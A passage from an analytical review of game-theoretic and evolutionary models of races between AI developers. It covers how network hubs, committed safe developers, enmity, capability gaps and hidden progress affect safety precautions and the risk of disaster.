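| Other neighbours each developer has, $n$ | Threshold for $p_r$ when $s = 1.5$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.38 |
| Very many | 0.33 |

When each hub has one neighbour besides the other hub, the threshold is the upper limit of the dilemma region in a well-mixed population, and with very many neighbours it falls to the lower limit, where safety becomes best for everyone. Large hubs help because they earn little from their race against each other and most of their income depends on how well their strategy does among developers who share it.

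This also explains much of the failure at low risk. At a disaster probability of 0.4, a safe hub with ten other neighbours earns less than a linked unsafe hub of the same size, even though safety is better for the population. Even a hub that converts to safety may not stay safe. It still has ten unsafe neighbours, so if only one of its rivals is safe, it earns 51 from that rival and 18 from the rest, a total of 69. Each unsafe neighbour earns 75.6, so the hub will probably switch back. Above a disaster probability of about 0.54, the neighbours earn less than 69 and the hub stays safe. Below that, it needs a second safe rival, or a neighbour or two who converted before it did.

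Cimpeanu and colleagues do not isolate why clustering helps. One possibility is that linked hubs on the clustered networks share many neighbours. A safe hub could then win over some of an unsafe hub's neighbours before the unsafe hub switches to safety, leaving it less exposed when it does. But until it switches, the unsafe hub also earns more from the neighbours that were won over, so the payoffs alone do not show that the net effect must be positive.

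On the clustered networks, hubs moved further towards safety than both developers with fewer links than average and those in between. The gap was widest at disaster probabilities of 0.65 and 0.78, where the networks also improved safety most. Hubs appear to lead the shift, as the mechanism implies. At very low disaster probabilities, where unsafe development gives developers the highest average payoff, hubs were unsafe too.

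### Long races

In long races, however, Cimpeanu and colleagues found more unsafe development on the same scale-free networks than in the well-mixed population, and still more when clustering was high. Most of the increase occurred where the population gains from speed, but some occurred where safety would have been better. The caption of their main diagram instead describes less unsafe development in both short and long races, but the payoffs support the increase in long races reported in their text and a separate plot.

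This is clearest from the four payoffs in a case plotted in the paper, where the detection probability is 0.6 and the disaster probability is 0.1. The prize adds only about 0.01 a round, so it can be left out.

| Developer | Rival | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1.00 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 2.04 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.86 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 1.15 |

This is the excess of caution that can arise in a long race, and it amounts to a prisoner's dilemma with the roles swapped. Speed is now the cooperative strategy, and caution is the one that pays at a rival's expense. In a well-mixed population safety spreads whatever the disaster probability, and everyone ends up with 1 instead of 1.15. (The threshold that the authors print for safety to spread in long races, about 0.64 here, leaves out detection and so holds only if unsafe developers are never caught.)

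Hubs then favour speed over safety, for the same reason that they favoured safety in short races. A safe hub with ten unsafe neighbours earns 20.4, but once they copy it, its payoff falls to 10. An unsafe hub with ten safe neighbours earns 8.6, well above the 2.04 that each neighbour earns from racing it. The neighbours therefore copy the hub too, and its payoff rises to 11.5.

The pull is weaker than in a short race. If the two hubs are linked, the unsafe one earns about 12.4 and the safe one about 12.0. Because this difference is small, a safe hub that compares itself with the unsafe one copies it only about 59 per cent of the time. With 30 other neighbours each, the figure rises to 97 per cent. An unsafe developer needs at least eight other neighbours to earn more than a safe one, and every developer on the lattice has three, so the lattice again changed little, as expected.

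The drawback appears when the disaster probability exceeds about 0.22, because safe pairs then earn more than unsafe ones. At 0.3, an unsafe pair earns 0.90 a round each, so unsafe development no longer benefits the developers as a group. Cimpeanu and colleagues nonetheless found that hubs in long races favoured unsafe development whether or not the population gained from it. This is partly because a hub's income depends on its size as well as its strategy. An unsafe hub with ten unsafe neighbours earns about 9 a round. A neighbour that turns safe earns 2.04 from racing the hub, so it almost always copies the much richer hub and becomes unsafe again. A large unsafe hub can also earn more than a smaller safe one and convert it. This explains how unsafe development can persist where it does harm, but not why hubs favoured it so regularly, since a safe hub of equal size earns more at that disaster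 probability.

The authors say this harmful increase is rare. But if a disaster also harms the public, some of the extra speed the authors count as beneficial innovation would count as harmful.

### Less regulation and more diversity

Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that unequal connections reduce the need for regulation. They think a long race requires very little, because hubs already encourage the risk-taking that would be too rare in a well-mixed population. In a short race, unequal connections narrow the range of conditions that call for intervention but don't eliminate it, so they still want rules when the prize is near or when nobody knows how near it is. They also advise regulators to study the actual network among developers first, because a model that treats all developers as alike could lead them to intervene unnecessarily.

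Their other lesson is that diversity is worth keeping, and perhaps increasing, as "a way to escape tensions" that a technology race creates. Diversity here means differences in how many connections developers have, so a more diverse network has larger hubs. The authors mention two ways to increase diversity, changing who is linked to whom and changing what information developers can see, and say that both need separate research. They expect the results to carry over to patent races and to the development of medicines, biotechnology and climate technology, where being first also brings a large reward. They also ran simulations in which some hubs were committed safe developers, and the results led them to favour intervention aimed at the best-connected developers.

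Applying the lesson about regulation requires knowing whether the race is short or long. Hubs restrain unsafe development when the prize is near but encourage it when the prize is distant, so a regulator who mistakes a long race for a short one would expect hubs to restrain unsafe development when they would encourage it. The case for increasing diversity has less support. The simulations compare only populations in which every developer has the same number of rivals and networks in which the numbers are extremely unequal, so they do not show that making a real industry somewhat more unequal would make it somewhat safer.

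The share of developers who are unsafe is also an imperfect measure of the danger they pose. If unsafe development fell from 100 per cent to 20 per cent, 200 developers out of 1,000 would still be skipping precautions, and it may take only one to cause a disaster that harms everybody. Because the results are averaged over 250 runs, a figure of 50 per cent could mean that half the developers are unsafe in every run, or that half the runs end with everyone unsafe. The two cases call for quite different policies, and the second is plausible because hubs can push a whole network towards safe or unsafe development.

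### What the simulations leave untested

The most important assumption may be that every link is a separate race with its own prize. A scale-free network of 1,000 developers with an average degree of 4 has about 2,000 links, and so about 2,000 prizes of 10,000. A hub with 30 rivals can win 30 of them. This assumption suits a company that competes in many separate markets, which is the paper's example. It suits a race to a single breakthrough much less well, because a hub could win that only once, however many rivals it had. In Han and colleagues' version with a single prize for the whole group, adding developers widened the dilemma region, so having many rivals hurts safety there even though it helps in the network version.

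Existing models may also overstate the prize for being first. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) points out that models of AI development mostly assume the winner takes nearly everything, whereas open and proprietary systems may coexist and serve different users. If they do, the prize is smaller relative to ordinary market income, and the race is more like a long one, in which hubs can favour speed.

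The simulations also assume that developers compare expected payoffs, so the chance of a disaster lowers an unsafe developer's score before any disaster happens. Real developers see their rivals' actual results. At a disaster probability of 0.5, an unsafe hub with ten unsafe neighbours has an expected payoff of 382.5, but one that has avoided disaster so far has earned 765, well above the 510 of a safe hub. Neighbours who copy successful survivors would therefore copy unsafe hubs that had been lucky. Whether hubs would still promote safety depends on how quickly disasters follow skipped precautions, which the model does not represent.

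All the developers are equally capable, so the simulations cannot separate the effect of having many connections from the effect of being more capable. Links never change, and developers copy only those they compete with. Every scale-free network has an average of four links per developer, although the theory of cooperation on networks suggests that extra links tend to make cooperation harder. The results also depend on adding up each developer's payoffs over its links. Averaging them instead removed nearly all of the improvement.

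The simulations also leave out developers who respond to what a rival does. Cimpeanu and colleagues expect such conditional strategies to matter little in short races and more in long ones, at least when everyone has the same number of links. It is unclear what effect they would have on a network with hubs. People do seem to respond to their rivals. In Fernández Domingos and Han's two-player experiment, a rival's choice in one round strongly predicted a player's choice in the next. If a hub's rivals answered each unsafe move with one of their own, the hub would lose some of its early gains from exploiting them, which might make safety easier to establish.

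### Later work

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication or a test of the AI race game on other networks. *Network Diversity Promotes Safety Adoption in Swift Artificial Intelligence Development* (2022), a conference paper by the same team, summarises the original simulations and adds no separate evidence. More recent studies have extended the game in other directions. For example, the version for more than two companies in *Humans Are More Diverse* puts them all in a single race, and the company with the most progress at the end takes the prize or splits it with any that tie.

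The closest later work on networks studies a different game. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) models organisations that each decide whether to attack others and whether to pay for their own defence. It uses the same kind of copying rule as the AI race simulations, and compares a well-mixed population with a square lattice on which everyone has four neighbours. In the well-mixed population, attackers and defenders coexisted under a broad range of conditions. On the lattice, defenders formed groups that held off attackers, and secure behaviour dominated over a much larger range of conditions.

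A lattice thus made a large difference in the cybersecurity game and almost none in the AI race, probably because the payoffs differ. In one of the cases that Bashir and colleagues examined, an undefended organisation loses 1 when a neighbour attacks it, while a defended one loses 0.4, including what it spends on defence. The attacker's gain drops from 0.55 to 0.05. An organisation therefore benefits from defending itself even when all its neighbours are attackers, and its defence makes attacking it less profitable. Safety in a short AI race gives no such protection. A safe developer surrounded by unsafe ones earns 1.8 from each of them, compared with 38.25 if it is unsafe too, and by staying safe it lets each of them win the whole prize.

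## The case for securing the most connected developers first

If hubs can lead a network towards safety, a regulator might not need to reach every developer. It could make a few hubs act safely and rely on other developers to imitate them. Cimpeanu and colleagues claim in their abstract that careful intervention on a minority of developers is "capable of influencing an entire population". This approach is attractive because inspectors would have to watch perhaps ten developers out of a thousand.

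The test of this idea used committed safe developers, who take precautions whatever they earn and never copy anyone. Modellers usually call such players zealots or pathological players. Other developers still race against them and can copy them.

### Earlier work on committed minorities

The precedents that Cimpeanu and colleagues cite include a book chapter by Pacheco and Santos (2011), *The messianic effect of pathological altruism*, and a study by Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2019), *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents*. The 2019 study looked at groups that vote on whether to accept a proposal. It found that adding artificial agents with fixed pro-social behaviour made fair outcomes more stable, even when a proposal needed few votes to pass.

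Whether a committed minority can tip a population depends on the game. Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, put committed cooperators into a well-mixed population of 10,000. In a stag hunt, where each player does best by matching what the others do, almost nobody else cooperated until committed players made up about 15 per cent of the population, at which point everybody did. In the prisoner's dilemma, committed cooperators had little effect at any share up to one half. In hawk-dove, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, adding committed cooperators made the other players cooperate less, because defectors exploited the committed ones.

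In the prisoner's dilemma on scale-free networks of 1,000 players, where connections are unequal, Cardillo and Masuda found a clear tipping point once committed players exceeded about 25 per cent. A likely reason is that unequal networks create a coordination problem, and committed players can tip the outcome. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* (Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos, 2009) also describes this coordination problem.

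A quarter of the population is a lot of developers to regulate, but Cardillo and Masuda placed their committed players at random. They noted that choosing players by their position in the network could lower the number needed. Cimpeanu and colleagues applied this approach to a model of the AI race.

### The experiment

On both kinds of scale-free network, Cimpeanu and colleagues made developers permanently safe in order of their number of links, starting with the most connected and stopping at the top 10 per cent, or 100 of the 1,000 developers. Few of these 100 are hubs, which the paper defines as developers with at least a third as many links as the most connected one. In such a network, the number of developers with at least $k$ links is roughly proportional to $1/k^2$, so there are only about nine hubs. By the same estimate, some of the 100 have only seven or eight links.

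The main plots cover four cases, all with $s = 1.5$.

| Race | Disaster probability | Best for developers as a group | Effect of converting the best connected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5 | Safety | Unsafe development falls sharply with the first hubs, then levels off |
| Short | 0.1 | Speed | Unsafe development falls gradually |
| Long | 0.3 | Safety | One committed developer usually converts everyone |
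| Long | 0.1 | Speed | Safety displaces speed just as easily |

### Short races

In the short race with a disaster probability of 0.5, most of the gain came from converting the hubs. Converting the next most connected developers brought a smaller gain, and further conversions added little. The effect was stronger on the highly clustered networks.

The payoffs suggest that commitment helps by keeping a hub safe long enough for a neighbour to copy it. An ordinary hub with ten unsafe neighbours and one safe rival soon gives up safety, because it earns 69 and the unsafe neighbours earn 75.6. A committed hub stays safe. Each unsafe neighbour then has about a 0.14 per cent chance per generation of copying it despite its lower payoff, so one of the ten should do so within about a hundred generations, and the simulations run for 10,000. The hub's payoff then rises to 118.2, and the other neighbours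 quickly follow.

Commitment also matters at the start of a run, when half the developers, chosen at random, are unsafe. An unsafe hub with five safe neighbours and five unsafe ones earns about 569, so its safe neighbours copy it. A committed hub in the same position earns 264, which is more than its unsafe neighbours earn, so they copy it.

That even start favours the committed hubs. If all ten neighbours are unsafe and no safe hub is nearby, a committed hub earns 18 while each neighbour earns 75.6, and in practice nobody copies it. The hub would need more than 42 unsafe neighbours to out-earn them. Cardillo and Masuda began with everyone defecting except the committed players, which may partly explain why they needed so many. If nearly everybody in an industry already cuts corners, it would look more like their simulations, and securing its hubs might achieve much less than the plots of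 Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest.

To check that position mattered and not just the number of developers converted, Cimpeanu and colleagues converted the same 100 developers in a different order, starting with the best-connected developers below the hubs and ending with the hubs. The steep early improvement disappeared, even though the developers converted first were still better connected than most. Both orders end with the same 100 developers committed, so the test compares how much each conversion adds along the way. A regulator that can supervise only a few developers gets far more from supervising the hubs.

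At a disaster probability of 0.1, where the developers would earn more by being fast, committed hubs slowed the population only gradually. Cimpeanu and colleagues report that most unconverted developers stayed fast. At this probability, an unsafe hub earns about 825, while a committed hub of the same size that is linked to it, with ten other neighbours who have copied it, earns 511.8. Safety therefore spreads little beyond the committed hub's own followers. At a probability of 0.5, the safe hub converts the unsafe one, and safety spreads to that hub's neighbours.

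The policy does most where it is most needed, but the match isn't exact. Near the bottom of the dilemma region, a safe hub of this size still earns less than a neighbouring unsafe hub, so committing the hub to safety should achieve little there.

### Long races

In long races, a single developer committed to safety, 0.1 per cent of the population, was usually enough to make all developers act safely if it occupied the largest hub. This happened at a disaster probability of 0.3, where safety is better for the group, and also at 0.1, where developers would all earn more by being fast.

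The largest hub is so effective here because its size leads neighbours to copy it, whichever strategy it follows. With 70 unsafe neighbours it earns about 143 a round, while a typical neighbour earns a few units. After they have all copied it, it earns 70, still far more than they do.

Part of the result for a single developer may also come from how the simulations are set up. They have no random switching, so a population that becomes entirely safe stays that way, while one that becomes entirely unsafe except for one committed developer can always start to change again. In a short race, the payoff differences are so large that this asymmetry may never matter. But copying in a long race is noisy, and 10,000 generations give the population many chances to drift into the all-safe state, which it cannot leave. Adding occasional random switches to unsafe development would be a useful check.

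The same reasoning applies to a hub committed to *unsafe* development, perhaps because a government backs it regardless of its losses. In a long race, it should spread unsafe development through the network just as easily. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested committed unsafe developers only in the well-mixed population, so nobody knows how much damage one such hub could do, or whether a committed safe hub could contain it.

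They do suggest that conditional strategies, which their simulations leave out, might reverse the loss of speed that committed developers cause in long races.

### Populations without hubs

Cimpeanu and colleagues committed 10 per cent of developers in a well-mixed population to always acting safely, and found that the other developers' behaviour hardly changed. They report nearly identical results on lattices.

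In the short race at a disaster probability of 0.5, with ten committed developers and 90 unsafe ones, a committed developer earns about 6 per rival and an unsafe one about 42. At this level of risk, no number of committed developers would make safe development earn more than unsafe development. Adding them increases the payoff to unsafe development, because unsafe developers then have more safe rivals to beat. Near the top of the dilemma region, the race becomes a coordination problem, but ten committed developers still have little effect. If the other developers start evenly split between safe and unsafe, the ten lower the disaster probability at which safety spreads by only about 0.01.

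Cimpeanu and colleagues think committed developers could have a larger effect in a well-mixed population if copying were much noisier. Cardillo and Masuda found a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where weaker selection let committed players raise cooperation, though without a tipping point.

### Extra money and speed

A government might also support the committed developers. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested two forms of support in short races on the highly clustered networks. The first added 200 a round to each committed developer's payoff, as if it were winning whole prizes at twice the normal speed. The second added 10 million, a thousand times the value of the prize, so that any neighbour that compared itself with a committed developer would copy it.

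Funding worked better when the risk of disaster was low, and acceleration worked better when it was high, but the improvement was very slight in both cases. The authors concede that targeting a very small minority is "not sufficient to mitigate the race tensions entirely".

Even an unlimited subsidy achieves little, probably because it leads a hub's neighbours to copy its safe strategy but does not give them any of the money. A developer linked to a funded hub and to one unsafe rival earns 52.8 after it turns safe, while the rival earns at least 75.6. The next time the developer compares itself with that rival, it almost certainly becomes unsafe again.

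These variants also used far fewer committed developers than the main experiment. The authors chose 10 per cent of the *high-degree* developers at random. They don't give the number, but it would be roughly one per network if "high-degree" means hubs, as it does elsewhere in the paper, and each network has about nine hubs. They explain the result by saying that the share of committed developers was too low and that extra support could not make up for it.

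This explains much of the difference between the supplement and the abstract. The strong claims rest on converting developers to safety in order of how connected they are, including all the hubs, while the reported failure comes from converting a few hubs at random. The two results are compatible, but together they support a narrower claim than the abstract makes. In a short race with a substantial risk of disaster, committing most of the hubs to safety makes development much safer but doesn't make every developer safe. A tiny minority can lead the entire population to safety only in long races.

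The further claim that targeting hubs brings safety without sacrificing innovation, even when the type of race is uncertain, is harder to defend. It fits the paper's short races reasonably well, but the long races contradict it because innovation there is very easy to stifle, as the paper acknowledges. A regulator that does not know which race it faces cannot treat a commitment imposed on the largest hub as a precaution with little downside, unless it thinks the public harm from a disaster outweighs the lost speed.

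### What a committed developer assumes

A committed developer stays safe whatever the payoff. The model assumes that regulation can produce such a developer at no cost to anyone, and it leaves out how a regulator would do so. The payoffs suggest how much a hub would gain by breaking its commitment. At a disaster probability of 0.5, a committed hub with ten unsafe neighbours earns 18 a round and could earn 382.5 by joining them. Even if all its neighbours were safe, the hub would still gain by exploiting them until they reacted. Something outside the game, whether a legal duty or a payment, therefore has to hold the hub to its commitment the whole time, and each has its own costs.

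In the simulations, committed hubs also always act safely. Real supervision would miss some violations, and none of the simulated hubs is safe only, for example, nine times out of ten.

A committed hub also cannot lose its position in the model. Every unsafe rival may beat it to the prize, round after round, yet it keeps all its links and is still there to be copied when a neighbour finally turns safe. A real company that kept losing might run out of money or customers first. And because every developer in the model is equally capable, a regulator that slows down a hub never hands the lead to a less careful developer close behind.

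## The case that trailing developers are the greater danger

When developers differ in capability, how careful a leader can be without losing its lead depends on who is close behind. Economists and political scientists have studied this mostly with equilibrium models rather than models of imitation. In an equilibrium, no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. In Han and colleagues' basic game, a disaster hurts only the developer who skipped precautions, but the models below assume that it hurts everyone in the race. A trailing developer therefore has some reason to want a careful leader, even though it would rather win.

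Trailing developers could make a race more dangerous by pressuring the leader to cut corners or by causing a disaster themselves. The evidence that they pressure the leader is more consistent. Whether they are also likely to cause a disaster themselves depends on assumptions that differ between models.

### Pressure on the leader

This work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report later published as a journal article in 2016. Each team in its model has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

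A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, $1 - e$ if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e = 0$ teams don't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

These payoffs, which Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, write out in full, are enough to work out the leader's choice when everyone knows everyone's capability. Let the leader be ahead of the second team by a gap $\Delta$ and choose safety $s$. If the second team accepts defeat, it expects $(1-e)s$. To win, it has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must be just below $s - \Delta$, which is also what it then expects to earn. It undercuts the leader if

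$$s - \Delta > (1-e)s, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to $\Delta/e$, capped at 1, without losing the race. If the gap $\Delta$ is 0.2 and enmity $e$ is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6, the second team could win with safety just under 0.4. That team's expected payoff would then also be just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 from losing.

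| Leader's gap, $\Delta$ | Leader's safety | Second team's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |

The second team's safety comes from a formula in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which generalises the model. The second team is always less careful than the leader, but it loses, so its carelessness never causes a disaster directly. Instead, it keeps the leader from being more careful.

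Lower enmity has the same effect as a larger gap. Bova and colleagues use this to study a windfall clause, under which the winner gives away part of an extremely large profit. If the winner gives half to causes that every team values as highly as winning, effective enmity drops from 0.5 to 0.25. A leader with a gap of 0.2 then raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.8.

### Which team to restrain

The same payoffs can be used to ask what happens if a regulator forces some teams to be fully safe. (Armstrong and colleagues don't consider this; the figures follow from their rules, again with enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2 between the leader and the second team.)

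| Teams bound to full safety | Disaster risk with two teams | Disaster risk with a third team 0.05 behind the second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| The leader only | 20% | 90% |
| Everyone except the leader | 0% | 0% |

Binding the leader makes it lose the race, but with two teams the world is still safer. The second team can win with a safety level just below 0.8, so it has no reason to take more risk than that. With a third team close behind, the second team can't be so careful. It leads the other unregulated team by 0.05, so it chooses a safety level of only 0.1. In this example, binding the leader increases the risk whenever the third team is within 0.2 of the second.

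Restraining every developer except the leader removes the risk entirely, because the leader can then be fully safe and still win. This is about the strongest support the model gives for restraining trailing developers. The result depends on the leader preferring safety when nobody threatens its lead, which follows from the assumption that precautions have no drawback except lost speed. A leader that also saved money by skipping precautions might skip them even when its lead was secure.

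More competitors usually increase the risk of disaster, because they narrow the gap between the two most capable teams. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and $\mu$. With $n$ teams, the average gap between the best two is $\mu/(n+1)$. If $\mu = 0.4$ and $e = 0.5$, the average risk of disaster is 73 per cent with two teams and 87 per cent with five. They advise encouraging teams to merge.

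### What rivals know about each other

All of this assumes that capabilities are public. If each team knows only its own capability, it can't tell how close its nearest rival is. It then bases its safety level on its own capability, and the weakest teams take the most risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' solution, a team with capability $x$ chooses safety of $x/(en - e + 1)$, again capped at 1.

The strongest team still wins, so the winner can be reckless only if every team is weak. That is less likely with more teams, so adding teams can even reduce risk when capability matters a great deal. At $\mu = 5$ and $e = 0.5$, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

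Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when teams don't know even their own capabilities. With two teams, $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, the risk is zero in that case, 33 per cent when each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent when all capabilities are public. The researchers call this an information hazard, meaning that the knowledge does harm. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. At $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.5$, the risk is 78 per cent when capabilities are private and 67 per cent when they are public.

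How much of this survives if luck plays a part in who wins? Emery-Xu and colleagues replace the rule that the highest score always wins with

$$\Pr(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}},$$

where $k_i$ and $k_j$ are the two scores, $e$ is here the base of natural logarithms, and $m$ measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 in score wins 55 per cent of the time at $m = 1$ and 77 per cent at $m = 6$. As $m$ grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

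Revealing capabilities now makes rivals compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners on safety if they learn they are close. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when $m$ is above about 6, and less dangerous when $m$ is below that. When luck matters more, rivals who know they are close have less to gain from slightly reducing their safety, so both quickly become more careful. But a weak state that doesn't know its rival's strength keeps taking risks, and it now sometimes wins.

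That last point is a real change. Once luck can put a trailing developer in front, its recklessness is dangerous in itself.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States expanded its own programme rapidly. Soviet leaders had exaggerated their missile strength, and by 1961 the Americans knew it. Emery-Xu and colleagues take this as a case of a state rushing because it wrongly thought it was behind. Their own figures don't fit that reading well, because most of the build-up came after the United States learned that it was ahead. It had 40 missiles in 1961, against four Soviet ones, and more than 1,000 by 1965.

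The space race after Sputnik fits better. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority, but sped it up once a public launch showed that a close rival was ahead. These historical cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because they were chosen, one for each combination of gap and secrecy.

### When a trailing developer gambles

A losing developer can also do harm if its system is dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average, with weight $\gamma$ on the winner's safety and $1 - \gamma$ on the loser's. This multiplies the safety of states that don't know their capabilities by $\gamma + (1-\gamma)(1-\eta)$, where $\eta$ is enmity. With equal weights and enmity of 0.9, the factor is 0.55, so safety falls by 45%.

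This is because part of each state's caution now protects a victory that its rival may win. An earlier draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the losers tend to be the less capable states, which also cut the most corners.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, looks more closely at when a trailing state takes the risk. In its model, two states gain knowledge over time and decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. A state can also deploy a weaker version that it understands well. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives it a better chance of winning than the weaker one would, but also a higher chance of causing a disaster that harms both states. A state that has fully mastered the technology no longer causes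 disasters.

Winning is worth 0 in their model, losing costs $e$, and a disaster costs 1. To get a feel for the trailing state's decision, suppose that the leader will otherwise win safely. If the trailing state deploys now, it wins with probability $p$ and causes a disaster with probability $\delta$. A win saves it $e$, and a disaster costs it an extra $1 - e$ compared with losing, so gambling pays if

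$$e\,p > (1-e)\,\delta.$$

If the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, a state with enmity of 0.3 needs at least a 47 per cent chance of winning before it gambles. With enmity of 0.6, it needs only about 13 per cent. A state too far behind to have such a chance gives up.

The full model gives a similar pattern. When enmity is moderate or the trailing state is weak, it holds back, and the shared risk is lower than it would be if the trailing state caught up. When enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it gambles, and the risk falls if it catches up. The leader may also deploy early to stop its rival from doing something reckless. (In a laboratory race between pairs of people, Fernández Domingos and Han also linked falling behind to unsafe choices.)

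For bitter rivals, a wide gap can therefore be worse than a close race, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found. The results differ because of what a trailing developer can do in each model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, once the leader has chosen $\Delta/e$, the second team could still win by taking fewer precautions, but winning isn't worth the extra risk, and a loser's technology does no damage. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a trailing developer has a chance to deploy first, or to succeed or cause a disaster after the leader's attempt has failed. These assumptions look closer to AI development, where several companies release systems at different times. But the developers that gamble in this model are only those close enough to have a real chance, a much smaller group than everyone behind the leader.

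Making the technology safer doesn't always help either. A small safety improvement can raise the total risk by making a reckless deployment worth trying. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version if its chance of disaster is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the trailing state can hold back in equilibrium, and above 20 per cent the leader can too.

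### Who should slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. The firms in their model can respond to each other at every moment. Fudenberg and Koh contrast this with Armstrong and colleagues' model and with a 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in which developers make one decision they can't revise.

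Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability $A$ is its starting level plus its progress since then. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard rate (the chance per unit of time) stays constant or rises the further the firm is above the threshold. A pause doesn't end the danger immediately, because the existing system remains above the threshold until safety catches up.

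A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, firm $i$ earns profit at the rate $\exp(\alpha A_i - \beta A_j)$, with $\alpha > \beta > 0$. Its profit rises with its own capability, $A_i$, and falls less steeply with its rival's, $A_j$.

Suppose both firms are at the safety threshold and the hazard above it is a constant $\lambda$. If both race instead of advancing at speed $g$, each firm's profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, but each faces the hazard $\lambda$. Joint restraint is therefore better for both if $\lambda$ is larger than $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. If a firm's rival will race regardless, slowing down reduces the firm's profit growth by a larger amount, $(1-g)\alpha$, because the rival doesn't slow down too. These two amounts divide the possible values of $\lambda$ into three regions.

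| Hazard | With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $g = 0.5$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Below 0.5 | Constant racing is an equilibrium; permanent joint restraint is not |
| Between the two | 0.5 to 1 | Both are equilibria |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Above 1 | Restraint is an equilibrium; constant racing is not |

When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

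In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With an effective hazard of 0.9, a discount rate of 3 and the other values as in the table, two level firms earn 0.40 per unit of their initial profit rate from permanent restraint and 0.345 from racing. But a leader that is slightly ahead and slows down until its rival catches up earns only 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing, less than it would get by racing from the start. A leader that expects this will race, even though both firms would prefer mutual restraint.

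In the equilibrium with restraint, the trailing firm always races until it has caught up. The leader may race for a while, but it then pauses, or advances only as fast as the threshold, until its rival draws level. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader starts at the threshold with a capability of 0.20 and its rival starts at 0.10. With the threshold moving at 0.5, the rival catches up in 0.2 units of time, and both firms then keep pace with safety. If safety is too far behind, though, the leader never stops racing.

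In this model, the trailing firm should go as fast as it can. Only the most capable system creates danger, so the trailing firm adds no risk by catching up. Moving fast also earns it more and shortens how long the leader has to wait. Slowing the trailing firm down would make the leader less willing to hold back.

This is nearly the opposite of the advice suggested by Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a wide gap allows the leader to be careful. Fudenberg and Koh's leader can wait because it expects its rival to hold back too once they are level. In a contest that one firm wins outright, the rival would have no later chance to hold back in return. Their conclusion also depends on the trailing firm being harmless. If both firms were above the threshold and each firm's system could cause its own disaster, a trailing firm that raced would add to the danger. Their model also has only two firms,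 so it leaves out the possibility that a third might race past both.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour restraint. A higher hazard does so because it makes racing less attractive to the firms themselves. But when the hazard rises in proportion to distance, everyone racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

### Hidden progress

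AI companies often have more capable systems than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag $L$ between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals can't see the progress until deployment, when it also begins to affect profits and risk.

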